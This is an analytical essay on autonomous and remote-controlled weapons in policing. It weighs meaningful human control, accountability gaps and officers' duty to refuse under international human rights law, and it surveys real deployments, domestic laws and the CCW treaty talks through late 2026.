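It is unclear how much human involvement counts as meaningful control. Heyns suggested that people might keep such control by writing the original program and having a real opportunity to override the machine, provided that events did not move too fast for them to use it. Under Shany and Shereshevsky's narrower test, an operator must be able to intervene in the actual targeting decision while the weapon is engaging the target.

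Heyns's looser version fits badly with his own argument. If an operator supervises 20 robots and stops none of them, one of them may kill a person nobody has thought about. The dignity argument seems to require someone to approve the use of force against that person, which is close to remote control. A chance to stop the robot would be enough only if the purpose of control were to catch mistakes or identify someone to blame.

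### Looking for someone to hold responsible

Article 2(3) of the Covenant obliges states to provide an effective remedy to anyone whose rights they violate. Principle 22 of the Basic Principles requires reports and an effective review when police officers kill or seriously injure someone, and Principle 23 gives the people affected, or their dependants, access to an independent process that includes the courts. Heyns treats accountability as part of the right to life, so that a failure to hold anyone accountable is itself a violation of that right.

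Common Dreams' *Police Use of Drones May Threaten Human Rights* (2014) quotes him asking "who is responsible if things go wrong" when officers are less personally involved in using force. Human Rights Watch answers that probably nobody would be responsible for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. It accepts that anyone who built or used the weapon with clear intent to kill unlawfully could be prosecuted, but it is concerned about killings that no person intended or foresaw.

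Convicting a robot would be purely symbolic. Human Rights Watch points out that a robot cannot be punished because it cannot suffer, and Heyns called jailing or fining one futile.

Principle 24 requires governments to hold superior officers responsible if they "know, or should have known" that officers under their command are using unlawful force and don't do everything in their power to prevent, suppress or report it. Human Rights Watch argues that a superior often could not foresee what a complex machine would do, and could not punish the machine afterwards.

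The point about foresight is strong for the first unexpected killing but much weaker for the next, because a police chief who sends out the same model after it has shot a harmless man should know the risk. The point about punishment matters less, because Principle 24 refers to preventing, suppressing or reporting unlawful force, and a chief can do all of that by withdrawing the robot and calling in investigators. Many legal systems also punish people who cause a death through gross negligence, so a chief who deployed a badly tested machine might be guilty of a crime himself, whatever the rules on responsibility for subordinates.

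Programmers might not foresee the harm. Human Rights Watch quotes a commentator who compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Heyns told the United Nations that probably no single person would understand how all the parts of an autonomous weapon interact, because so many people would help to make it. A programmer who wrote a faulty line of code may have had no way of knowing what another team's sensor would feed into it.

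Victims could sue the manufacturer, and some lawyers have proposed a form of strict product liability, under which victims would not have to prove fault. But many victims can't afford to sue, and American law protects defence contractors. Human Rights Watch explains that a contractor is generally immune from liability for a design defect in military equipment if the US government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Under a separate exception for combat, contractors owe no duty of care to people targeted by authorised military action.

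These defences would help manufacturers much less in policing. The combat exception concerns military action, and the design defence depends on the US government approving a military design, which doesn't happen when a city buys a robot for its police. A company that hid a known danger would lose the design defence anyway. In most police cases, the manufacturer therefore looks like a more promising defendant than Human Rights Watch suggests, although a victim would still have to pay for the lawsuit and prove what went wrong inside the machine.

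### Whether the state can fill the gap

A simpler answer to the accountability gap is that the Covenant places the duty to provide a remedy on the state. A state can investigate a killing, admit that it was unlawful, compensate the family and withdraw the weapon without finding a guilty individual. In *McCann*, the European Court of Human Rights held the United Kingdom responsible without naming one.

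In 2013 Heyns suggested that states might put more emphasis on their own responsibility and less on that of individuals. He also suggested assigning responsibility before anyone used the weapon, dividing it among the people involved, and requiring a review of the recordings after every lethal use. A robot can record what it detected and did, which gives investigators better evidence than a frightened officer's memory or the accounts of loyal colleagues. A machine could therefore improve the remedy for a family that mainly wants to know what happened.

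Compensation leaves other needs unmet. Human Rights Watch stresses that punishment deters future violations and recognises the wrong to the victim. When the treasury pays, the people who chose the weapon may lose nothing. The group also cites the UN Human Rights Committee's view that failing to investigate and, where appropriate, prosecute can be a separate breach of the Covenant. "Where appropriate" means that a state does not breach the duty to prosecute if nobody has committed a crime. Officers who kill through an honest and reasonable mistake often escape punishment too, as the soldiers in Gibraltar did.

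Even so, the soldiers could explain what they had believed, and the court could judge whether they had good reason to believe it. Questioning a machine this way can't produce an answer that bears on guilt, so the inquiry has to move to the people who tested, bought and deployed it. This can work if the state names them in advance and gives them enough control to deserve the blame. It fails where the state wanted the killing, because a government that sends robots to shoot its opponents will not investigate itself. Without a guilty individual, there may also be nobody for a later government or a foreign court to try.

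### The officer who refuses

Several of the Basic Principles assume that whoever uses force is a person. Principle 18 requires governments to select officers with suitable moral, psychological and physical qualities, and to review their fitness periodically. Principle 25 protects officers from punishment for refusing an order to use force in breach of the standards, or for reporting colleagues who use such force. Under Principle 26, an officer who kills or seriously injures someone cannot plead superior orders if he knew the order was manifestly unlawful and had a reasonable opportunity to refuse. The superior who gave the order is also responsible.

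These rules give legal support to Human Rights Watch's argument that a ruler with autonomous weapons need not fear that police will refuse to fire on their own people. Police have legal reasons to refuse as well as compassion, because the standards protect officers who refuse, while those who obey can be prosecuted. Heyns warned in 2013 that governments could use autonomous weapons to suppress demonstrations, and repeated the observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups.

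One objection is that a robot is equipment, like a pistol, and Principle 18's requirement of moral fitness applies to the officer who carries the weapon. On this view, the police must test and certify the robot as they would any weapon, while the duties in Principles 18 and 26 stay with the people who deploy it. If a minister orders a technician to activate robots against a peaceful crowd, she can refuse, and Principle 25 should protect her.

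This is probably the right reading of the text, and it prevents officials from blaming the machine. But it doesn't restore the protection that comes from needing many people to agree. If a ruler orders 200 officers to fire on a crowd, any of them might refuse, and a few refusals may lead others to do the same. A ruler with 200 autonomous robots needs only one willing technician and can replace any who refuse. Remote-controlled weapons keep more of the protection, because an operator has to decide on every use of force and can refuse.

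## What have police used, and what rules have followed?

East Germany put weapons on its western border that needed no operator. About two and a half million people had left for West Germany between 1949 and 1961, when the government built the Berlin Wall. It reinforced the rest of the border with mines and automatic-fire devices. The best known of these devices, the SM-70, was a cone of explosive and metal fragments fixed to the fence. It went off when someone climbing the fence disturbed a wire, without a guard deciding to fire.

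After reunification, German courts convicted three former East German leaders, Fritz Streletz, Heinz Kessler and Egon Krenz, over the deaths of people who had tried to cross the border between 1971 and 1989. The men argued that their acts had not been crimes under East German or international law at the time. In *Streletz, Kessler and Krenz v. Germany* (2001), the European Court of Human Rights held that they could not defend themselves by citing a border policy that "flagrantly infringed fundamental rights", above all the right to life. The judges objected to the mines and automatic-fire devices because of their "automatic and indiscriminate effect", and in the same passage they objected to the guards' orders to protect the border at all costs.

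The case is a weaker precedent against autonomous weapons than it looks. Someone climbing a fence threatens nobody, so police may not kill him by any means, and the guards' rifle shots were just as unlawful. The court also objected to automatic and indiscriminate effects together, and software that could tell a climber from a gunman would be automatic without being indiscriminate. The judgment is more relevant to responsibility. Nobody had decided on any individual death at the wire, yet the courts punished some of those who had run the policy. They could do so only because the state that wanted the killings had collapsed.

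### What companies offered in 2014

Heyns's 2014 report to the United Nations General Assembly listed unmanned products aimed at police and private security firms. He relied largely on company pages and press stories, so the list is better evidence of what was for sale than of what police used. The South African company Desert Wolf made the Skunk Riot Control Copter, a drone meant to control crowds without endangering protesters or security staff. The BBC reported that year that a mining company had ordered 25 of them, which makes Heyns's example of drones sent against striking miners more plausible.

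The American firm Chaotic Moon Studios was developing a drone that could fire an 80,000-volt dart at an intruder or a fleeing suspect. Another American firm, Vanguard Defense Industries, had built the Shadowhawk, a drone that could carry grenade launchers, a shotgun or a Taser with a range of 100 feet. The Shadowhawk could therefore be a lethal or a less-lethal weapon, depending on what its owner attached.

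The clearest case of force without a human decision was an automatic tear-gas system that Heyns attributed to the German company VDI Technologiezentrum. It released gas if an intruder ignored a warning and went further into a restricted area. It works on the same principle as the border fence, but with a warning and milder force. As described, it would gas anyone who kept going, including a firefighter or a deaf cleaner who had not heard the warning. It arguably fits the definition of an autonomous weapon, although Heyns wrote in the same report that such weapons were not yet in use. He called robots in Brazil and the United Arab Emirates "autonomous", but they only monitored crowds.

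Heyns wanted an independent panel in each country to test police weapons as complete systems, including the sights and the instructions, in conditions such as darkness. He also wanted specific limits for each device, such as a rule against using Tasers on people standing on walls, because they could fall. That limit is harder to follow from the air, since a camera pointed straight down gives a poor idea of how far someone might fall.

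### Dallas, 2016

On 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, an Army veteran, shot and killed five police officers in Dallas at the end of a protest against police killings, then held out in a college building. Negotiations failed after several hours. Early the next morning police sent a bomb-disposal robot towards him carrying about a pound of explosive and detonated the explosive, killing him. This was widely reported as the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. In 2018 a grand jury declined to charge the officers involved in killing Johnson.

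People controlled the robot remotely and made every decision. Saving officers' lives was a legitimate objective and Johnson was plainly willing to kill again, so the hard question is whether killing him was necessary. The police chief, David Brown, said that the other options would have exposed his officers to grave danger. That is a good reason not to rush a gunman, but it doesn't explain why police could not keep waiting. Under Heyns's test, the threat must be seconds away, and the standoff had already lasted hours. But Johnson could have fired at any moment and had told negotiators that he had planted bombs. Whether the killing met the test depends on whom he could still have harmed when the robot went in.

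The weapon the police improvised also raises a separate problem of precaution, because it could kill Johnson but could not subdue him. A department that expects to send robots to armed standoffs has time to equip them beforehand with less lethal weapons, and Principle 2 of the Basic Principles supports doing so.

### San Francisco and Axon, 2022

AB 481, a California law passed in 2021, requires police to get an elected body's approval for their policies on military equipment, including robots. Under that law, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 on 29 November 2022 for a policy that allowed police to use remote-controlled robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk and that risk outweighed any other option. On 6 December, after protests, the board reversed itself, barred police from using robots for deadly force and sent the issue back to a committee.

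As written, the first policy was closer to Principle 9 than many of the national statutes Heyns reviewed. A more serious worry than the legal threshold was that police might use lethal force sooner once it carried no risk to themselves. Even a well-drafted threshold offers limited protection if officers more readily believe that a situation meets it.

Axon, which makes the Taser, met resistance when it proposed a less-lethal drone. On 2 June 2022, nine days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, its chief executive, Rick Smith, announced plans for remotely operated Taser drones in schools. Weeks earlier, the company's own AI ethics board had voted 8–4 against even a limited trial with police. Axon paused the project within days, but nine board members still resigned. They objected that the company had bypassed them and that the scheme would need constant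 surveillance, and both objections applied even with a human operating the drones.

### Gas from the air, and guards for schools

In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas on farmers marching towards Delhi. Israeli forces had done the same to protesters at the Gaza border fence in 2018. People controlled the drones in both cases, but this did not make the gas any more selective, because a canister dropped into a crowd affects whoever is standing there.

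Software plays a larger part in the gun turrets that the Associated Press found Israel using in the West Bank in 2022. They fired tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets, and used AI to track targets. The manufacturer, Smart Shooter, said that a person always decided whether a target was legitimate. This is a company's claim about its own product, and it deserves as much caution as a claim that the product is autonomous. Even if it is true, an operator who mostly confirms targets the software has locked on to uses less judgement than one who has to find them himself.

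The Texas company Campus Guardian Angel has offered American schools drones that human pilots in a distant control room would fly at an attacker, using pepper spray or ramming the attacker with the drone. Florida funded a trial in 2025. Many American police departments also send drones to emergency calls ahead of their officers. Those drones usually carry cameras rather than weapons, and although software may fly the route, that does not involve deciding whether to use force.

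Many police forces already hold large databases that link faces and other biometric data to criminal records. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024), Amnesty International thinks it would be "a short step" to feed these into a weapon that targets suspects. This may be technically easy, but it would depart far from the standards, because a facial match can establish who someone is and what he has been convicted of, but not whether he is about to kill anybody.

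In August 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) still treated the spread of autonomous weapons to policing as a future risk. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) warns that autonomous weapons designed for use against people, "if developed", might end up in law enforcement, where their use would probably be incompatible with human rights law. Activists say that drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few armed conflicts, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

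### What human rights bodies have said

In 2010, Philip Alston called for urgent attention to robotic weapons, "especially but not limited to uses for warfare", according to the chapter *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Human rights bodies have since addressed these weapons in general comments, documents in which an expert body explains how it reads a treaty. General comments carry considerable authority but are not binding by themselves, unlike the treaties, which bind the states that have joined them.

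The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights acted first, adopting General Comment 3 on the African Charter's right to life in November 2015. Under the comment, any machine autonomy in selecting human targets or using force "should be subject to meaningful human control". This sentence appears in the part on armed conflict, but "the use of force" is broad enough to describe policing too, and it would be odd if the Commission demanded more human control over attacks on enemy fighters than over force against citizens. Amnesty points out that the Commission also reads the Charter as protecting a "dignified life". Heyns based much of his case for human control on that idea.

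The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, addressed autonomous weapons in General Comment 36 (2018). It said that, in war or in peace, states should not develop and operate those that lack human compassion and judgement without first establishing that using them would comply with article 6 and the rest of international law. Because this position covers peacetime, it applies to police weapons too, and the burden of proof falls on the state.

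Amnesty draws further arguments from the same document, in which the Committee counts "injustice" and "lack of predictability" among the elements that can make a killing arbitrary. Amnesty calls injustice "an intrinsically human quality", but injustice here describes what happens to the victim, so a killing by a machine can be just or unjust regardless of what the machine understands. Amnesty has a better argument about predictability. A machine that follows fixed instructions cannot keep reassessing a changing scene, while one that adapts raises Heyns's worry about unpredictable weapons again. Engineers might reduce this problem by letting a machine adapt only towards less force, but they would still have to show that it stayed within that limit.

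General Comment 37 (2020), on peaceful assembly, contains the firmest rule, and Heyns led its drafting after joining the Committee. Fully autonomous weapons that can use lethal force on participants without meaningful human intervention "must never be used" to police an assembly, however well they perform. This prohibition is narrower than the one Heyns recommended in 2016 with Maina Kiai, then the UN's expert on freedom of assembly. They wanted to prohibit all autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control, and urged "the greatest caution" with force delivered by remote control. The 2020 wording does not expressly cover a machine that can only spray tear gas, but other parts of the comment restrict its use, because police may use gas on a crowd only as a last resort, after a warning and a real chance to disperse.

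Heyns had also asked the UN human rights office in 2014 to convene experts on less-lethal and unmanned weapons. The office published its *Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* in 2020. Researchers at the Geneva Academy and Heyns's institute in Pretoria led the drafting. The guidance, which is also not binding, applies the principles of necessity, proportionality and precaution to particular devices. For example, police should generally fire rubber or plastic projectiles only at the lower body of a violent person who poses an imminent threat of injury. An autonomous weapon that followed this rule would have to pick that person out of a crowd and hit the lower body.

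### Why the weapons talks leave police out

States have discussed autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers in war. A 2001 amendment extended the treaty to civil wars but excluded "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots", so it does not cover much of the force that police use.

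In a 2016 report to the General Assembly, Heyns said that other UN bodies did not play the same role in domestic law enforcement as the Human Rights Council, and that there would be "a clear protection gap" if the Council neglected these weapons. The Council has since done some work on new weapons technology, but the study it commissioned in 2022 concerned the military domain.

The CCW's group of governmental experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) spent 2024 to 2026 drafting elements of a possible agreement. The GGE's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, refers throughout to international humanitarian law (IHL), attacks and parties to a conflict, but never mentions police or human rights law. Two of its provisions could still have helped regulate police use. A weapon used only to injure would count as a LAWS despite the word "lethal", and human control had to ensure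 compliance with "international law, in particular IHL", which leaves room for other law.

That room seems to have shrunk by September 2026, when the group adopted its final report. In the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, describes human control as a way to comply with international law "applicable in armed conflict". Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced major changes at the last minute.

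The most useful addition for policing would be a ban on weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch asked for one in January in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), which doesn't mention police. In August the ICRC proposed wording that would prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons systems "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". Amnesty argues that such a ban would rule out autonomous weapons in law enforcement, because police use weapons almost exclusively against people.

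That conclusion does not follow directly if the treaty is limited to war. A ban on use would apply only in armed conflict, though a ban on development could still keep the weapons from reaching police suppliers. Coverage also depends on the definition. The ICRC's phrase describes the East German fence exactly, but the December draft covers only systems that "identify, select, and engage" a target, and a tripwire cannot identify one. Human Rights Watch worries that "identify" could narrow the scope. Amnesty's own proposal avoids the first problem by calling for a treaty that covers both war and policing.

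### Where the talks stood after November 2026

In Geneva on 21 November 2026, states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed negotiations on binding rules. Midway through the conference, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The convention decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block an agreement.

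In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) describes how the text weakened overnight. Russia refused the word "negotiate", "protocol" became "instrument", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions disappeared. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass could look half empty.

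States disagree about whether war needs new law. At the September meeting, Russia said that existing law was enough and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States also opposes new binding rules, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint in March 2026. Britain wanted to keep the work in the CCW and ground it in humanitarian law, China favoured a mandate that everyone could accept, and Austria pressed for a negotiated protocol to separate "the acceptable and the unacceptable". None of the September statements by Russia, Britain, Austria or China mentioned policing, so even if Austria had won the protocol it wanted there, the rules for police might not have changed.

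The General Assembly is a better place to raise the subject, because it can decide by majority and its remit extends beyond war. In December 2023 it asked for views on the humanitarian, legal and ethical problems of autonomous weapons, and Amnesty wrote about law enforcement in its response. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* shows how broad support had become by October 2026. Such resolutions do not bind states, but a majority in the Assembly could start treaty negotiations that no single government could veto.

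### Laws on armed police robots

Binding rules specific to armed police machines come mostly from domestic law, and the American rules are patchy. North Dakota's 2015 drone statute forbids police to authorise drones armed with lethal weapons, but not less-lethal ones. Virginia goes further and bars police from deploying weaponised drones, with a narrow exception for certain government facilities. A 2018 federal law prohibits flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon unless the Federal Aviation Administration authorises it. California's AB 481 also covers ground robots, but it leaves approval to each city or county.

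These laws depend on whether a machine flies, what it carries or who approved the purchase, and none of them distinguishes between an officer and a machine deciding to use force. North Dakota's ban covers a drone with a rifle even if an officer controls every shot, but it does not cover an autonomous drone with pepper spray or a wheeled robot like the one in Dallas.
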